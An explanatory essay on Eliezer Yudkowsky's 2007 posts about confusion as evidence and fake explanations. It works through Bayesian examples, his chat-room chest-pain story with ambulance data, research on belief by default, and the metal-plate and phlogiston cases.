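# Yudkowsky's "Your Strength as a Rationalist" and the Mysterious Answers posts: confusion as evidence

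## The 2007 posts and the idea of a belief that rules things out

"Your Strength as a Rationalist," a short blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in August 2007, is about confusion, the feeling that an observation or report does not fit one's model of the world. A model here is a set of beliefs that makes some observations more likely than others. Yudkowsky treats confusion about a story as evidence that either the model or the story is false, so a person who dismisses the feeling loses information. The post was prompted by a chat-room report of chest pains, which he explained away and which turned out to be made up. It belongs to a series of essays about explanations that sound informative but rule nothing out.

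Yudkowsky writes on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. His draft book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) lists his affiliation as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto. The 2007 posts first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. Most people now read them on LessWrong. According to the LessWrong entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009 and used his old posts as its first content.

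### Dates and order

The LessWrong wiki, which the Alignment Forum also carries, dates the series "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" from 28 July to 11 September 2007. The opening date is right, but the closing date is only approximate, since the last essay on the wiki's list, "Truly Part of You", is dated 21 November in the archive at GreaterWrong (2007), an alternative front end to LessWrong.

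"Your Strength as a Rationalist" is dated 11 August 2007. The later discussion page *Seq Rerun Your Strength as a Rationalist* gives the same date, and GreaterWrong adds the time, 12:21 a.m. That time appears to be in Universal Time. If so, it was still the evening of 10 August in New York, and a citation to the 10th is not necessarily wrong.

People also disagree about which series the post belongs to. The wiki places it in "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions". The 2015 ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* regrouped 333 posts into twenty-six lettered parts, according to Rob Bensinger's release note. The table of contents in GreaterWrong's *Map and Territory (Sequence)* lists "Your Strength as a Rationalist" as essay 26, in part C, "Noticing Confusion". Part D, "Mysterious Answers", begins at essay 30. LessWrong's current sequence page, *Mysterious Answers*, follows the book and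 so does not include the post.

The 2007 order is the better guide to how the argument developed. Yudkowsky began on 28 July with what a belief is for, and on 5 August discussed how to divide limited confidence among several outcomes. The post on confusion came next in the argument, followed by two on the probability theory behind it (12 and 13 August) and two on hindsight (16 and 17 August). He did not turn to the empty explanations that gave the series its name until "Fake Explanations" on 20 August.

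### Beliefs that pay rent

*Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, the essay of 28 July, opens with the riddle of the tree that falls in a forest where nobody hears it. One person says it makes a sound, because the air vibrates. Another says it makes none, because no brain processes the vibrations. Yudkowsky asks what each of them expects to happen. If they left a sound recorder by the tree, or attached an electroencephalograph to any brain in the world, both would expect the same results. They disagree about the word "sound" but agree about everything in the forest that either could check.

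In his contrasting case, someone drops a bowling ball from a roof beside a large clock. The person believes that gravity is 9.8 metres per second per second and that the building is about 120 metres tall. From these beliefs the person can work out what to expect to see and hear. The fall takes √(2 × 120 / 9.8) seconds, or just under five, so if the second hand was on the 12 at release, the crash should come at about the 1. (The sound takes another third of a second to reach the roof, which the essay ignores.) Such beliefs *constrain anticipation*, meaning that they lead a person to expect some outcomes and not others. A crash with the hand at the 4 would mean that something was wrong with the height, the clock, the ball or the physics.

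In the essay, Yudkowsky accepts beliefs about things nobody can see, such as the atoms in a brick, as long as they connect, through however many steps, to something the believer could experience. His invented example of a belief with no such connection is a literature professor's claim that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is a "retropositional author", as shown by the "alienated resublimation" in his books. The professor can explain resublimation only as a mark of retropositional writing. A student can learn both claims, pass the quiz, and still have no idea what to expect on opening one of the novels. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs, which are connected only to each other, "floating".

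Yudkowsky advises readers to ask what their own beliefs predict and, better still, what must *not* happen if those beliefs are true. A belief that rules nothing out is compatible with any outcome.

This test has two limits. Yudkowsky intends it for arguments over a "seemingly factual question", so failing to predict anything is no objection to a moral principle. The test also works more readily on groups of beliefs than on single ones. The figure for gravity, for example, doesn't predict when the crash will come without the height of the building. A sound statement in physics may therefore rule out nothing when taken alone.

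### Popper's version

Long before Yudkowsky's 2007 posts, the philosopher of science Karl Popper had argued that a good theory forbids things. He made the idea central to his account of science in the 1930s, and in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he wrote that a good theory is a prohibition, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. In an example close to Yudkowsky's concerns, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. Popper observed that a follower of Freud could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, while a follower of Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority, with each man needing to prove that he dared. Popper thought this ability to explain both acts, which admirers saw as a strength, was the theories' great weakness. He contrasted them with Einstein's prediction that the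 sun's gravity would bend starlight, which the eclipse observations of 1919 could have contradicted.

In its simplest form, though, Popper's criterion is logical: a theory either excludes an observation or does not. Many beliefs exclude nothing outright. For example, the claim that paramedics nearly always take a patient with chest pains to hospital is compatible with any single case in which they leave without the patient. Popper knew that probability statements were a problem for his criterion, so he proposed a methodological rule under which scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as ruled out. A probabilistic account doesn't need this agreement, because a hypothesis can rule things out *to a degree*. Under such an account, we can calculate how much confidence in a hypothesis should fall when an improbable result occurs and how much it should rise when an expected one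 does. Popper denied that success could make a theory more probable.

### Three outcomes and one unit of probability

The underlying rule is that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes, given a hypothesis, sum to 1, so assigning more probability to one outcome leaves less for the others. Yudkowsky makes this point informally in "Focus Your Uncertainty", which LessWrong's *Rationality Reading Group* summarises. Someone whose job is to explain events after the fact has 100 minutes to prepare, and does not yet know which event will occur. Time spent on an excuse for one outcome can't be spent on another, so even someone who only wants to sound wise afterwards needs to know which outcomes are likely.

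A morning train can be on time, late or cancelled. Hypothesis A, that the line is reliable, gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Hypothesis B is the *maximum entropy* hypothesis, which spreads probability evenly over all the outcomes, at one third each, and so predicts none in particular.

Two numbers describe an observation. The *likelihood ratio* is the observation's probability if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The *surprise*, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the observation had before it occurred. A fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise, and four heads in a row have four.

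| Outcome | Probability on A | Probability on B | Likelihood ratio, A to B | Surprise on A | Surprise on B | Belief in A afterwards, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.90 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 0.15 bits | 1.6 bits | 73% |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 4.3 bits | 1.6 bits | 13% |
| Cancelled | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 4.3 bits | 1.6 bits | 13% |

Because A assigns 0.90 to the train being on time, it has only 0.10 left for everything else. An on-time train favors A over B by 2.7 to 1, while a late train favors B over A by nearly 7 to 1. A late train does not strictly refute A, which allowed for one on one morning in twenty, but it lowers the probability of A from 50% to 13%. A cancellation the next day lowers it to about 2%, if the two mornings are independent.

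The surprise columns come closest to what Yudkowsky means by confusion. Someone who believes A is hardly surprised by a punctual train and very surprised by a late one, while someone who believes B is mildly and equally surprised whatever the train does. Suppose a colleague falsely reports that today's train was cancelled. The believer in A is surprised, which is a sign that something is wrong with either A or the colleague's report. The believer in B gets no such sign, because B makes the false report as probable as the true one. This is what Yudkowsky means when he writes that a rationalist's strength is the ability "to be more confused by fiction than by reality".

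Ruling out many outcomes is a virtue in a theory only if the theory turns out to be right. When outcomes are about equally likely, as with a fair die, the flat distribution is the correct belief. On this railway, A has the lower average surprise only if the train is on time on more than about 66% of mornings. Below that, the flat hypothesis does better than A's confident prediction.

### Why nobody can expect to be persuaded

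The last column of the table also shows that the expected belief in A after seeing the train is the same as the belief before. If A and B start at even odds, the chance of a punctual train is the average of 0.90 and 0.33, about 62%, and the chance of trouble is about 38%. So belief in A has a 62% chance of rising to 73% and a 38% chance of falling to 13%. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is 0.45 + 0.05, which is 50%.

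This is no accident of the numbers. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the post of 13 August, Yudkowsky derives it from the rule that a hypothesis H must be true either along with some piece of evidence E or without it:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is the present degree of belief, and the right side is the average of the two degrees of belief a person might hold after looking. The two sides are equal, so a person who expects, on balance, to be more convinced tomorrow should be more convinced today. Yudkowsky named the theorem, but the theorem itself is old. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the LessWrong wiki entry on the post, lists its other names as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

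The two possible changes in belief can differ in size. If belief in A starts at 95% instead of 50%, a punctual train lifts it only to 98%, while a late one drops it to 74%. A confident believer should expect many small increases in confidence and an occasional large drop. It also follows that if seeing E would support H, then failing to see E must count against H, perhaps very slightly. "Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence", posted on 12 August, discusses this point.

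People with training get this wrong. *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, asked readers to start with the beta(2,2) distribution, a bell-like curve of belief about an unknown chance of success, and to say what curve they should expect to hold after two more observations. Most of the blogger's fellow Bayesians answered incorrectly. A typical wrong answer was beta(3,3), a narrower curve that results from adding the one success and one failure expected on average. But two successes or two failures are also possible, and they shift the curve to one side. Averaged over all the cases, the curve is beta(2,2), the one they started with.

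Yudkowsky's own example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described in 1631 how their accusers reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a virtuous one, since witches dissemble. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. Fleeing proved her guilt, and so did staying, because the devil had supposedly held her there. Someone who heard of only one case might have found the reasoning plausible, but Spee had seen accusers reach the same verdict from opposite evidence. If a virtuous life is evidence of witchcraft, a wicked life must be evidence of innocence, which no accuser was prepared to say.

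Yudkowsky spells out several such reversals. One is the wartime argument that the absence of sabotage proved the existence of a Japanese-American network of saboteurs. By that reasoning, actual sabotage would have to count as evidence against the network. He then tells the reader to pay attention to the feeling that this "seems a little forced". He had used the same phrase three days earlier (two by the site's dates) about his own handling of the chest-pain story. Here the feeling comes from a definite mistake, which is claiming that two outcomes both support a belief when only one of them can.

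The feeling depends on remembering what one expected, and that memory is unreliable. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that one's model would have predicted it. Suppose the believer in A hears that the train was late and now recalls having thought lateness quite likely. The surprise shrinks from 4.3 bits to one or two, and most of the loss that should count against A is left out. A person who would have recalled a forecast of 0.90 after any of the three outcomes has assigned probabilities that sum to 2.7 instead of 1, but no single morning will reveal the error. In the Spee post, Yudkowsky recommends writing the prediction down beforehand, as scientists do, though a listener in a chat room has seldom done so.

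## The chat-room report of chest pains

In *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, Yudkowsky recounts an exchange he witnessed years earlier in an IRC channel (a text chat room), and he warns that his memory of it may be imprecise. Someone in the channel said that a friend had felt sudden chest pains and called an ambulance, but the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left. The pains were now getting worse, and the person asked what the friend should do.

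The story puzzled Yudkowsky. He remembered reading that homeless people in New York called ambulances to get somewhere warm. The crews had to take them to the emergency room every time, even on the twenty-seventh call, because the ambulance company could otherwise face an expensive lawsuit. Emergency rooms were also legally required to treat anyone, whether or not they could pay. If that was right, a crew would have driven anyone with sudden chest pains straight to hospital.

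Then Yudkowsky remembered that his own doctor had several times stayed calm about symptoms that alarmed him, and had been right every time. Once the symptom was chest pain, and the doctor explained that it came from a muscle. So Yudkowsky told the channel that if the paramedics had said it was nothing, it must be nothing, since they would have taken the friend in if there were the slightest chance of serious trouble. Later the man who had asked came back and said that his friend had made the whole thing up.

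Yudkowsky's explanation did not match what he had believed a minute earlier. The homeless callers in New York weren't seriously ill either, but the crews took them anyway for fear of lawsuits. A reassuring medical opinion explains why paramedics might not worry about a patient, but not why they would drive away without him. To make the story fit, Yudkowsky had replaced "crews take everyone" with "crews take everyone who might be seriously ill", and he recalls that the fit "still felt a little forced". With both versions available, he could have explained the crew either taking the friend (they feared a lawsuit) or leaving him (it was nothing), so his beliefs about ambulances no longer constrained what he expected to happen.

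Yudkowsky concludes that he had all the information he needed, noticed the problem and then ignored it. By his own standard, he should have been "more confused by fiction than by reality". His sense that he was forcing the story to fit was a clue. This feeling is in practice a quiet strain at the back of the mind, and he wishes it had come as a siren and a neon sign reading "Either Your Model Is False Or This Story Is Wrong".

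### The report in numbers

The strength of the clue depends on how often crews leave real patients and how often people who invent such stories include that detail. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that people invent 5% of such reports, that 10% of the invented ones include a crew that leaves, and that crews leave 1% of real callers. Out of 10,000 reports, 500 are inventions, and 50 of those include the departing crew. The other 9,500 are true, and 95 of those include it. A listener who hears about the departing crew is therefore hearing one of 145 reports, 50 of them inventions:

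P(invented | crew leaves) = (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

The chance that the report was invented has risen from 5% to about 34%. If crews instead leave 10% of real callers, the detail appears in 950 true reports and 50 invented ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 1, so the chance that the report was invented stays at 5%.

An improbable report is evidence against its own truth only if some rival hypothesis makes the report more probable. If the friend had mentioned that he lived at number 83, that would have been improbable too. But someone making up the story is no more likely to pick 83 than a real caller is to live there, so the detail would not have changed the odds that the story was true. Surprise is a reason to look for a rival hypothesis, but how far to move towards it depends on the likelihood ratio.

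Even at 34%, the story is more likely to be true than invented. One reader of the post suggested comparing, in bits, how much evidence it takes to make lying a serious hypothesis with how much the oddity of the story provides. With the numbers above, a likelihood ratio of 10 provides 3.3 bits, while moving from 5% to even odds takes 4.2 bits. Yudkowsky had reason to be suspicious and ask questions, but on these figures he could not yet have concluded that the friend was lying.

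### How often crews leave

Ambulance records let us check the premise, at least for some countries. *Treat and release* (Wolthers, Mikaelsson and colleagues, 2024) examined 95,238 responses with lights and sirens in Region Zealand, Denmark, between January 2019 and September 2020. Chest pain was the most common complaint, and crews left 2,972 of the 22,119 patients who had it (13.4%) at the scene. If 13.4% replaces the 1% in the calculation and the other numbers stay the same, hearing that the crew left *lowers* the chance that the story was invented from 5% to just under 4%.

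The Danish crews always consulted a doctor before leaving anyone, but the records did not include their reasons for leaving patients. Some patients may have refused to go. A Finnish study, *Changing role of EMS*, gives reasons, but for all complaints together. Crews left 42% of 35,454 patients. In 72% of those cases they had treated the patient on the spot or saw no need for hospital, in 20% the patient went by car or taxi, and in 5% the patient refused. Practice also varies widely from place to place. *A patient-safety and professional perspective on non-conveyance in ambulance care*, a review of 67 studies, found that crews left between 3.7% and 93.7% of patients in general patient populations.

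Yudkowsky's belief was about American crews, who may have feared lawsuits more than Danish or Finnish ones do, and he formed it before 2007. The 1% figure may have been about right for New York at that time, but the post doesn't say where the friend lived, and people from many countries use IRC. It was reasonable for Yudkowsky to find the story odd, since Wolthers and colleagues also call it surprising that an ambulance sent to a life-threatening emergency would leave without the patient.

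If the friend lived somewhere like Zealand, both Yudkowsky's model and the story were false. A listener who knew that crews there leave behind about one in seven patients with chest pain would have felt no confusion and believed the made-up story. Yudkowsky's confusion would then have come from his own mistake about ambulances, and it would have been a coincidence that the story was also untrue. The advice on the neon sign would still have been good, because checking either possibility would have taught him something.

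The ambulance figures also describe patients, but the calculation is about reports that reach a chat room. A patient in hospital has no need to ask strangers whether to go there, so true requests for advice come disproportionately from people whom the crew left at home. The friend who invented the story also needed the crew to leave, or there would have been nothing to ask. Both the 1% and the 10% are therefore probably too low. It is safer to estimate how many real patients end up at home with worsening pains and ask a chat room for help, and compare that with how many people invent that entire story.

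### What readers objected

A commenter signing as DP argued that Yudkowsky had done nothing irrational, because a stranger had no reason to deceive him, compulsive liars are rare, and having read something somewhere about ambulances is not solid knowledge. Others replied that some people do deceive strangers for fun, and one had met lies on the internet far more often than chest pains. DP's point about liars is a reason to lower the starting figure of 5%, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio. If people invent only one such report in 200, the crew's departure raises the chance that this one was invented from 0.5% to about 5%, and DP is right to go on believing the story. But the man in the chat room seems to have told the truth as he knew it. The liar was his friend, who had deceived someone he knew rather than a stranger. Yudkowsky had to rely on both of them, and he knew nothing about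 the friend's record of honesty.

Another reader suggested that the story might be true but incomplete. The friend might have refused to go and left that out, or the crew might have had an urgent call to a car pile-up. Yudkowsky's sign lists only two possibilities, a false model or a wrong story. An incomplete story could count as a wrong one, but "wrong" would then include both missing details and hoaxes, so a listener could not infer "he made it up" from "something is wrong here". Suppose, again for illustration, that a further 3% of real callers send the crew away and leave this out of their reports. Of the 10,000 reports, 50 are then inventions with a departing crew, 95 are true as told, and 285 are true with something missing. The chance of invention drops from 34% to about 12%, and a missing detail becomes the most likely explanation, at 66%. The reader's proposed reply, "Are you sure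 your friend told you everything?", would have been useful in all three cases.

Some commenters cared more about what Yudkowsky told a man with chest pains than about what he believed. One wrote that the right answer was to get a second opinion at once, because the paramedics' verdict, even if correct, did not cover pains that had since got worse. On the illustrative figures, the patient was still about two-thirds likely to be real. Advising him to go to hospital might have saved his life, and would have done little harm if he did not exist. In Zealand, 11% of patients left by ambulance crews, for any complaint, were in hospital within three hours, and 22% within 48 hours. About 2% died within 30 days, including some already terminally ill. In a Swedish region, according to *Outcomes in patients not conveyed by emergency medical services (EMS)*, 0.7% died within a week. The crews were usually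 right to leave, but not reliably enough for a stranger to say it "must really be nothing".

This objection partly supports Yudkowsky's point. His reassurance depended on the forced explanation. If he had stopped at "I don't understand why they left him", he would have had no grounds for telling anyone not to worry. He could have avoided the bad advice just by taking his confusion seriously, without working out that the story was false.

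A commenter called Psy-Kosh questioned Yudkowsky's trust in doctors, since patients who are wrongly reassured may die before they can report the mistake, which would make doctors look more reliable than they are. Yudkowsky replied with a story about another friend, who was out walking one night when a blur with bright floating objects appeared across her vision, followed by a massive headache. She drew what she had seen as half-circles with their left sides missing. Yudkowsky had studied some neurology and feared a stroke. Her insurer's advice line told her to see a doctor in the next day or two, and the nurse who signed them in at the emergency room seemed unworried. It was a migraine. Yudkowsky knew about strokes because they matter to the study of the brain, but he didn't know the symptoms of migraine, which doctors see every day. He added that if it had really been a stroke, he would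 have noticed, and people would have been more likely to repeat the story.

That answers the worry about dead patients, at least where the patient is someone else. It gives less support to his confidence, because "several occasions" is a small sample. If doctors wrongly dismissed one alarming symptom in ten, five correct dismissals in a row would still happen 59% of the time. With both the migraine and the chest pains, Yudkowsky was uneasy about a patient whom medical staff had reportedly judged to be in no great danger. His own model was at fault in the migraine case and the story was false in the chat-room case, but he could not have told which from the unease alone.

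The first commenter on the post raised a more general problem, that people remember the times they overrode a feeling that proved right and forget the times it was wrong. The commenter added that someone who always expects the worst will also be right now and then, and will grow more confident each time. Another reader answered that this particular feeling is usually right, but offered no figures. Yudkowsky replied that quick perceptual judgments and slow deliberate ones can each lead to the truth or away from it, but he didn't say how often this feeling leads to the truth.

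The feeling of a forced fit is evidence of error only if it occurs more often when the model or the report is wrong than when both are right. If the listener's model is sound, 5% of reports are false, and the feeling accompanies 80% of false reports and 20% of true ones, then it raises the chance that a report is false to about 17%. If it accompanies 60% of true reports instead, the chance rises only to about 7%. The chat-room story is a single case of a false report that felt forced, and Yudkowsky remembered it because the deception came to light. It contains no information about *false alarms*, in which a person feels confused although both the model and the report are right. These are easy to miss because people seldom return to a chat room to confirm that an odd story was true. Experiments are needed to determine whether such feelings track error.

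### Do people believe by default?

Yudkowsky offers one excuse for having accepted the story. "We believe instinctively", he writes, while disbelief takes conscious effort. His footnote cites *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), in which the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone reported three experiments. The paper contrasts Descartes's view that people can understand a statement before deciding whether to accept it with Spinoza's view that understanding a statement already involves believing it, so people can reject it only afterwards.

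Yudkowsky described the evidence in *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an October 2007 post. In an earlier experiment, Gilbert and two colleagues showed people made-up facts, each followed by the word "true" or "false", and sometimes interrupted them. The interruptions barely changed how accurately people later identified the true statements (55% correct without interruption, 58% with it), but reduced accuracy on the false ones from 55% to 35%. In the 1993 work, people read crime reports in which the color of the text marked some statements as false, and then recommended a prison term. Those who also had to watch for the digit 5 recommended 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 5.83 when they made it look milder. Readers without the extra task recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years, respectively.

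More than a decade later, critics questioned the materials. One of the made-up facts was "a monishna is a star", and Hasson, Simmons and Todorov argued in 2005 that such statements are informative only if they are true, since nobody gains anything by remembering that a monishna is *not* a star. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated the procedure with real claims, some of which people knew enough to judge. Distraction cut accuracy from 55% to 45% on false claims about which the 36 participants had only weak beliefs, such as "tooth paste contains sulfur", much as Gilbert had found. On false claims that they could recognize as false, such as "soft soap is edible", accuracy fell only from 83% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Richter and his co-authors concluded that people quickly and easily check what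 they read against what they know.

Later work has divided along similar lines. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (*The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, 2019) found Gilbert's pattern for plausible statements and the reverse for implausible ones, where people more often misremembered true statements as false. Nadarevic and Bell (*Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, 2024) pointed out that a person who forgets a label and guesses "true" gives the same answer as a person who believed the claim. They showed 208 people advertising claims marked true or false and used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. People remembered both labels equally well, whether most of the claims were true or most were false. This counts against Gilbert's account of how people store falsehood, though a memory test given some minutes later is weak evidence of what happens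 in the first moment of reading.

Gilbert also has recent support. Three preregistered experiments in *Illusory implications* showed that merely seeing a claim changes what people believe about its consequences. Participants who had seen the claim that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 were more inclined to accept that it took place during the world wars. Familiarity alone can't explain this, because exposure also made people less inclined to accept statements that the claim contradicted. Porot and Mandelbaum's *Belief* also defends automatic acceptance, but adds a second, effortful process that rejects implausible claims when a person has attention to spare. The dispute remains open, but the evidence for belief by default is strongest when people know little about the subject or are distracted, and weakest when a claim conflicts with what they already know.

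Yudkowsky's experience in the chat room was of the latter kind. He had relevant beliefs about ambulances and noticed the conflict without trying. By his own account, the effort came afterwards, when he made the story fit "by dint of mighty straining". This is closer to Richter's description, in which an inconsistency is easy to detect but may be hard to resolve, than to the footnote's account of belief as effortless.

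## The metal plate, phlogiston and the vital force

The chest-pain explanation at least felt forced. Later in August 2007, Yudkowsky turned to *fake explanations*, which feel like knowledge to the person offering them even though they would have fitted the opposite outcome equally well. This is a problem for anyone who relies on confusion to detect mistakes, because a ready phrase can remove the confusion without correcting the mistake.

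### The plate by the radiator

In *Fake Explanations*, a physics teacher leaves a square metal plate next to a hot radiator, then turns it round before the students come in. The students touch the plate and find the side near the radiator cool and the far side warm. When the teacher asks why, some suggest convection currents in the air, others suggest strange metals in the plate, and nobody admits to not knowing.

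The story is a joke that Yudkowsky's footnote credits to a 2001 collection. An earlier edition, Verhagen (1995), *Science Jokes*, has a tile lying on a heater, one teacher, and one student who stammers, "Eh, maybe because of the heat conduction and so?" Yudkowsky keeps that line word for word. The 1995 version has no class full of students too proud to say "I don't know", so the story illustrates his argument but isn't evidence of how students behave.

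Yudkowsky asks what "because of heat conduction" would lead the student to expect. Ordinarily, heat conduction would make the side near the radiator feel warmer. If the student also uses it to explain why that side feels cooler, the explanation rules out neither result and amounts to a maximum-entropy hypothesis. The student would expect exactly the same things after saying "because of magic". Yudkowsky thinks the two answers differ only in literary genre, with one sounding like *Star Trek* and the other like *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*.

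The physics of heat conduction is far more restrictive than the phrase. For a plate heated along one edge, the diffusion equation is

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is the temperature, x is the distance from the heated edge, t is time, and α is the metal's diffusivity, a measure of how quickly it evens out differences in temperature. A spot warms up if it is cooler than the average of the spots on either side of it, and cools down if it is warmer. Once the plate has stood long enough for its temperatures to stop changing, they fall in a straight line from the hot edge to the cool one (if the faces lose no heat to the air). Two thermometer readings then fix the whole line, and a third tests it.

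A uniform plate in this steady state can't be warmest on the side away from its only source of heat. A student who applied the equation would therefore have become *more* puzzled and had to question something else, such as whether the plate had been there long.

The equation also gives a rough time for a reversed gradient to fade, L²/(π²α), where L is the width of the plate. For iron, α is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second, so a plate 30 cm wide takes between six and seven minutes. The temperature difference between its edges would by then have fallen to about 30% of its starting value, if the plate stood away from the radiator and lost no heat to the air. The radiator speeds this up. If heat keeps entering at the near edge and leaving at the far edge at the old rate, the two sides become equally warm after about three minutes, and the near side is warmer from then on. In Yudkowsky's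 post, a real physicist takes some measurements and announces that the plate was in equilibrium "two and a half minutes ago" and that someone then turned it round. The far side of an iron plate would still be slightly warmer at that point, but with aluminum the effect would be gone in under a minute.

One reader objected that trickery is the kind of hypothesis that can explain everything. That is true of "the teacher is up to something", but "the teacher turned the plate round" implies that the temperature difference between the two sides will shrink within minutes and then reverse, which anyone can check by waiting.

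### Guessing for marks

In a comment on the post, Anonymous_Coward argued that it wasn't irrational for the students to give their answers, though they might well agree that the answers were poor and might not even believe them. The commenter reasoned that "I don't know" has no chance of being right and "that seems impossible" must be wrong, because it happened, so it is sensible to think of as many hypotheses as possible and offer the most likely one.

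Yudkowsky replied that "I don't know" loses the gold star but is the rational answer for someone who doesn't know, and that a person who guesses at random can do worse than maximum entropy. Even a lucky guess gives the student only a string of words, like guessing the passphrase to the teacher's login. A student who has memorized the equations but doesn't do the calculation is no better off.

His point about doing worse is easiest to see with a scoring rule that another reader described. Students spread their probability over the possible answers and score the logarithm of the probability they gave the right one, adjusted so that an even spread scores zero. Suppose the choices are conduction, convection and radiation. A student who puts 80% on conduction and 10% on each of the others gains 1.3 bits if conduction is right and loses 1.7 if it is wrong. If the student has no idea, and each answer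 is right a third of the time, the student loses about 0.7 bits on average, and in the plate story none of the three answers is right.

But most teachers don't mark this way. Where a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, guessing is the best policy. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had not distinguished what a student should believe from what a student should say. The guess even constrains anticipation, since the student reasonably expects "heat conduction" to have some chance of earning a mark, but this expectation is about the teacher rather than the plate.

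Yudkowsky worries that students lose track of the difference. In *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, posted on 22 August, he recalls being proud at nine of knowing that light, sound and matter were all waves. Years later he spent three days, on and off, thinking about the wave equation before he saw why it was true, and realized that he'd had no idea what physicists meant by "wave". This is better evidence than the joke, because it describes a real person who mistook a password for knowledge. But it is a single case, recalled by an adult with an argument to make, and it doesn't show how many of the students who guess are fooling themselves.

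The same post shows how the phrase could be a useful start. The student thinks of heat conduction, asks what it means, and arrives at the diffusion equation, which does not predict a warmer far side. The student notices being confused. Perhaps the near side only *feels* cooler, because it is a better insulator and passes less heat to the hand. A thermometer would settle that. If the near side really is cooler, the student could hold a match to the plate and measure how the heat spreads.

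Yudkowsky treats a version of the "strange metals" answer as worth testing, and the physics behind it is sound. Skin touching an object quickly settles at a temperature between its own and the object's, and the better the object conducts and stores heat, the closer the skin comes to the object's temperature. By standard estimates, a hand at 33°C touching plastic at 60°C feels a surface of roughly 41°C, while iron at 50°C feels like 49°C. A plate with a plastic near side painted to look like metal could therefore have produced what the students felt without being turned. Two ordinary metals would not produce this effect as easily, because skin comes close to the true temperature of both.

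Turning a plate is much less trouble than building a disguised one, so the teacher's trick was the more likely explanation. But a student who said "strange metals" and meant "a thermometer will show that the near side is hotter" had a real, though false, hypothesis. Another student could have said the same words and meant nothing in particular. Yudkowsky's account doesn't show which kind of student had spoken, but the teacher could have found out by asking what the thermometer would read.

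### Phlogiston and the soldiers

Yudkowsky's next case is phlogiston. For most of the eighteenth century, chemists believed that anything that burns contains this substance, which escapes as flame and leaves ash behind. According to the theory, a flame in a closed jar goes out because the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold, and charcoal leaves little ash because it is almost pure phlogiston. In *Fake Causality*, Yudkowsky argues that chemists never used the theory to predict what would happen, and said that the air must be saturated only after they had watched the flame go out.

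To explain why nobody noticed, he borrows an example from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed methods for reasoning about cause and effect with probabilities. A soldier wants to count the soldiers in his line. He sees one man in front of him and one behind, so he counts three, including himself. He asks the man behind him how many he sees, and the man says three. The soldier adds the two numbers and gets six, which counts both him and his neighbor twice.

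A better method uses two separate counts. The soldier at the front tells the man behind him "one", that man adds himself and passes back "two", and so on down the line. A second count starts at the rear and moves forward in the same way. In a line of five, the man in the middle hears "two" from the front and "two" from the back, adds himself, and gets five. Nobody passes on a total, so no soldier is counted twice.

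Pearl's belief networks work in much the same way. Rain makes a sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. A forward message goes from cause to effect, so a person who learns from the radio that it is raining should expect a wet sidewalk. A backward message goes from effect to cause, so a person who sees a wet sidewalk should think rain more likely. That increase in the probability of rain must not then be counted as new evidence that the sidewalk is wet.

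Suppose the chance of rain is 20%, and an unreliable friend says the sidewalk is wet. If the friend is four times as likely to say so on a rainy day as on a dry one, the chance of rain rises to 50%. The listener then reasons that rain makes sidewalks wet, takes this as new support for the friend's remark, and updates again. This raises the chance of rain to 80%, and another round raises it to 94%, even though the only evidence is still the friend's one remark.

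Yudkowsky thinks this is how phlogiston came to seem like an explanation. Chemists saw that fire was hot and bright and gave phlogiston the properties it needed to produce that heat and light, which was a backward message from effect to cause. Later they remembered only that phlogiston was hot, which seemed to imply that fire would be hot, and they mistook their original observation for a successful prediction.

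A simplified calculation shows why the heat of a flame was not evidence for phlogiston. Suppose a chemist who has never seen fire believes that burning releases a substance, which is equally likely to be hot, cold or neither. After feeling a flame, the chemist decides that the substance is hot. The revised hypothesis gives heat a probability of nearly 1, so it appears to be favored by about 3 to 1 over a rival that gives each outcome a probability of one third. But the chemist's hypothesis before touching the flame also gave heat a probability of one third, so the true likelihood ratio is 1. Hindsight bias hides the difference because the chemist remembers the revised hypothesis as the original one. The link between phlogiston and heat then feels like any other fact about causes, so introspection will not reveal that the explanation is fake.

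Yudkowsky's remedy is to test theories on future observations instead of past ones. Taken literally, this would rule out most of the evidence in geology and evolutionary biology, which mostly explain things that have already happened. One reader suggested a more exact rule, under which old facts can support a theory as long as it explains more bits of information than its creators put into it. A fact that nobody used to build the theory supports it as well as a new one would, provided that people keep honest records of which facts they used.

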